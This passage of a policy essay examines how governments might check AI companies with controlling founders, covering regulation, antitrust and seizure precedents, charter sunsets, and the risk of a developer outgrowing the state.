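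The government could exclude Anthropic from defence work, but this didn't change who held the company's votes, and Anthropic still went public in November. The dispute also complicates the idea that outside control makes AI safer, because the elected government wanted fewer restrictions on a model, while a company whose founders and trustees answer to no voters wanted more. People who approve of Anthropic's position can cite the dispute to show why insulation from outside control can be useful, and people who think elected officials should decide how the military uses AI can cite it just as well to show what is wrong with that insulation.

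Governments also have stronger powers, such as seizing property and breaking up companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, but Congress can give that authority if the government pays compensation. Courts can break up monopolies, though this doesn't necessarily remove their owners. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the successor companies and became richer.

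Regulation could limit a controlling founder without changing who owns the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay is especially relevant to lock-in because it would slow any growth of a small lead into a decisive one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulated. The plan was still only a proposal in early December.

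### If a company could influence the state

All these limits depend on the government remaining stronger than the company and willing to act against it. A developer with decisive AI might change that by lobbying more effectively, shaping public opinion or becoming indispensable to the army and civil service. The appeals court described a mild version of this problem, in which a private supplier might alter a system the state relies on. The Pentagon could remove Claude because other companies sold comparable models. If only one company had a model good enough to defend the country, the government would find it much harder to punish that company. Competition therefore helps keep governments strong, as well as limiting each developer directly.

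Voters could lose influence too. Trammell and Patel acknowledge the fear that democracy depends on the economy needing workers. They suggest people could keep some power because they could still cause serious damage. Jan Kulveit, another critic whom Mowshowitz cites, expects people to lose this leverage too, since AI could take over policing and defence. Kulveit's objection seems stronger in the long run, but it depends on governments handing those jobs to systems the public can't control.

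If a company did become more powerful than the state, its charter would matter mainly because it determined who held control when that happened. Ten years of secure voting control might be enough for lock-in if the company overtook the state during that time. A seven-year sunset on that voting control could therefore do more to prevent lock-in than bringing back the rule against perpetuities, although even seven years might be too long.

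Legal documents could also keep their force if governments or companies trained powerful AI to obey existing law. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the American constitution might shape the very distant future if AI-run institutions enforce their principles. A corporate charter could last in the same way. An AI that enforced property rights exactly as written would protect a purpose trust's votes long after everyone had forgotten why its founder wanted them, unless the law also let people take those votes away.
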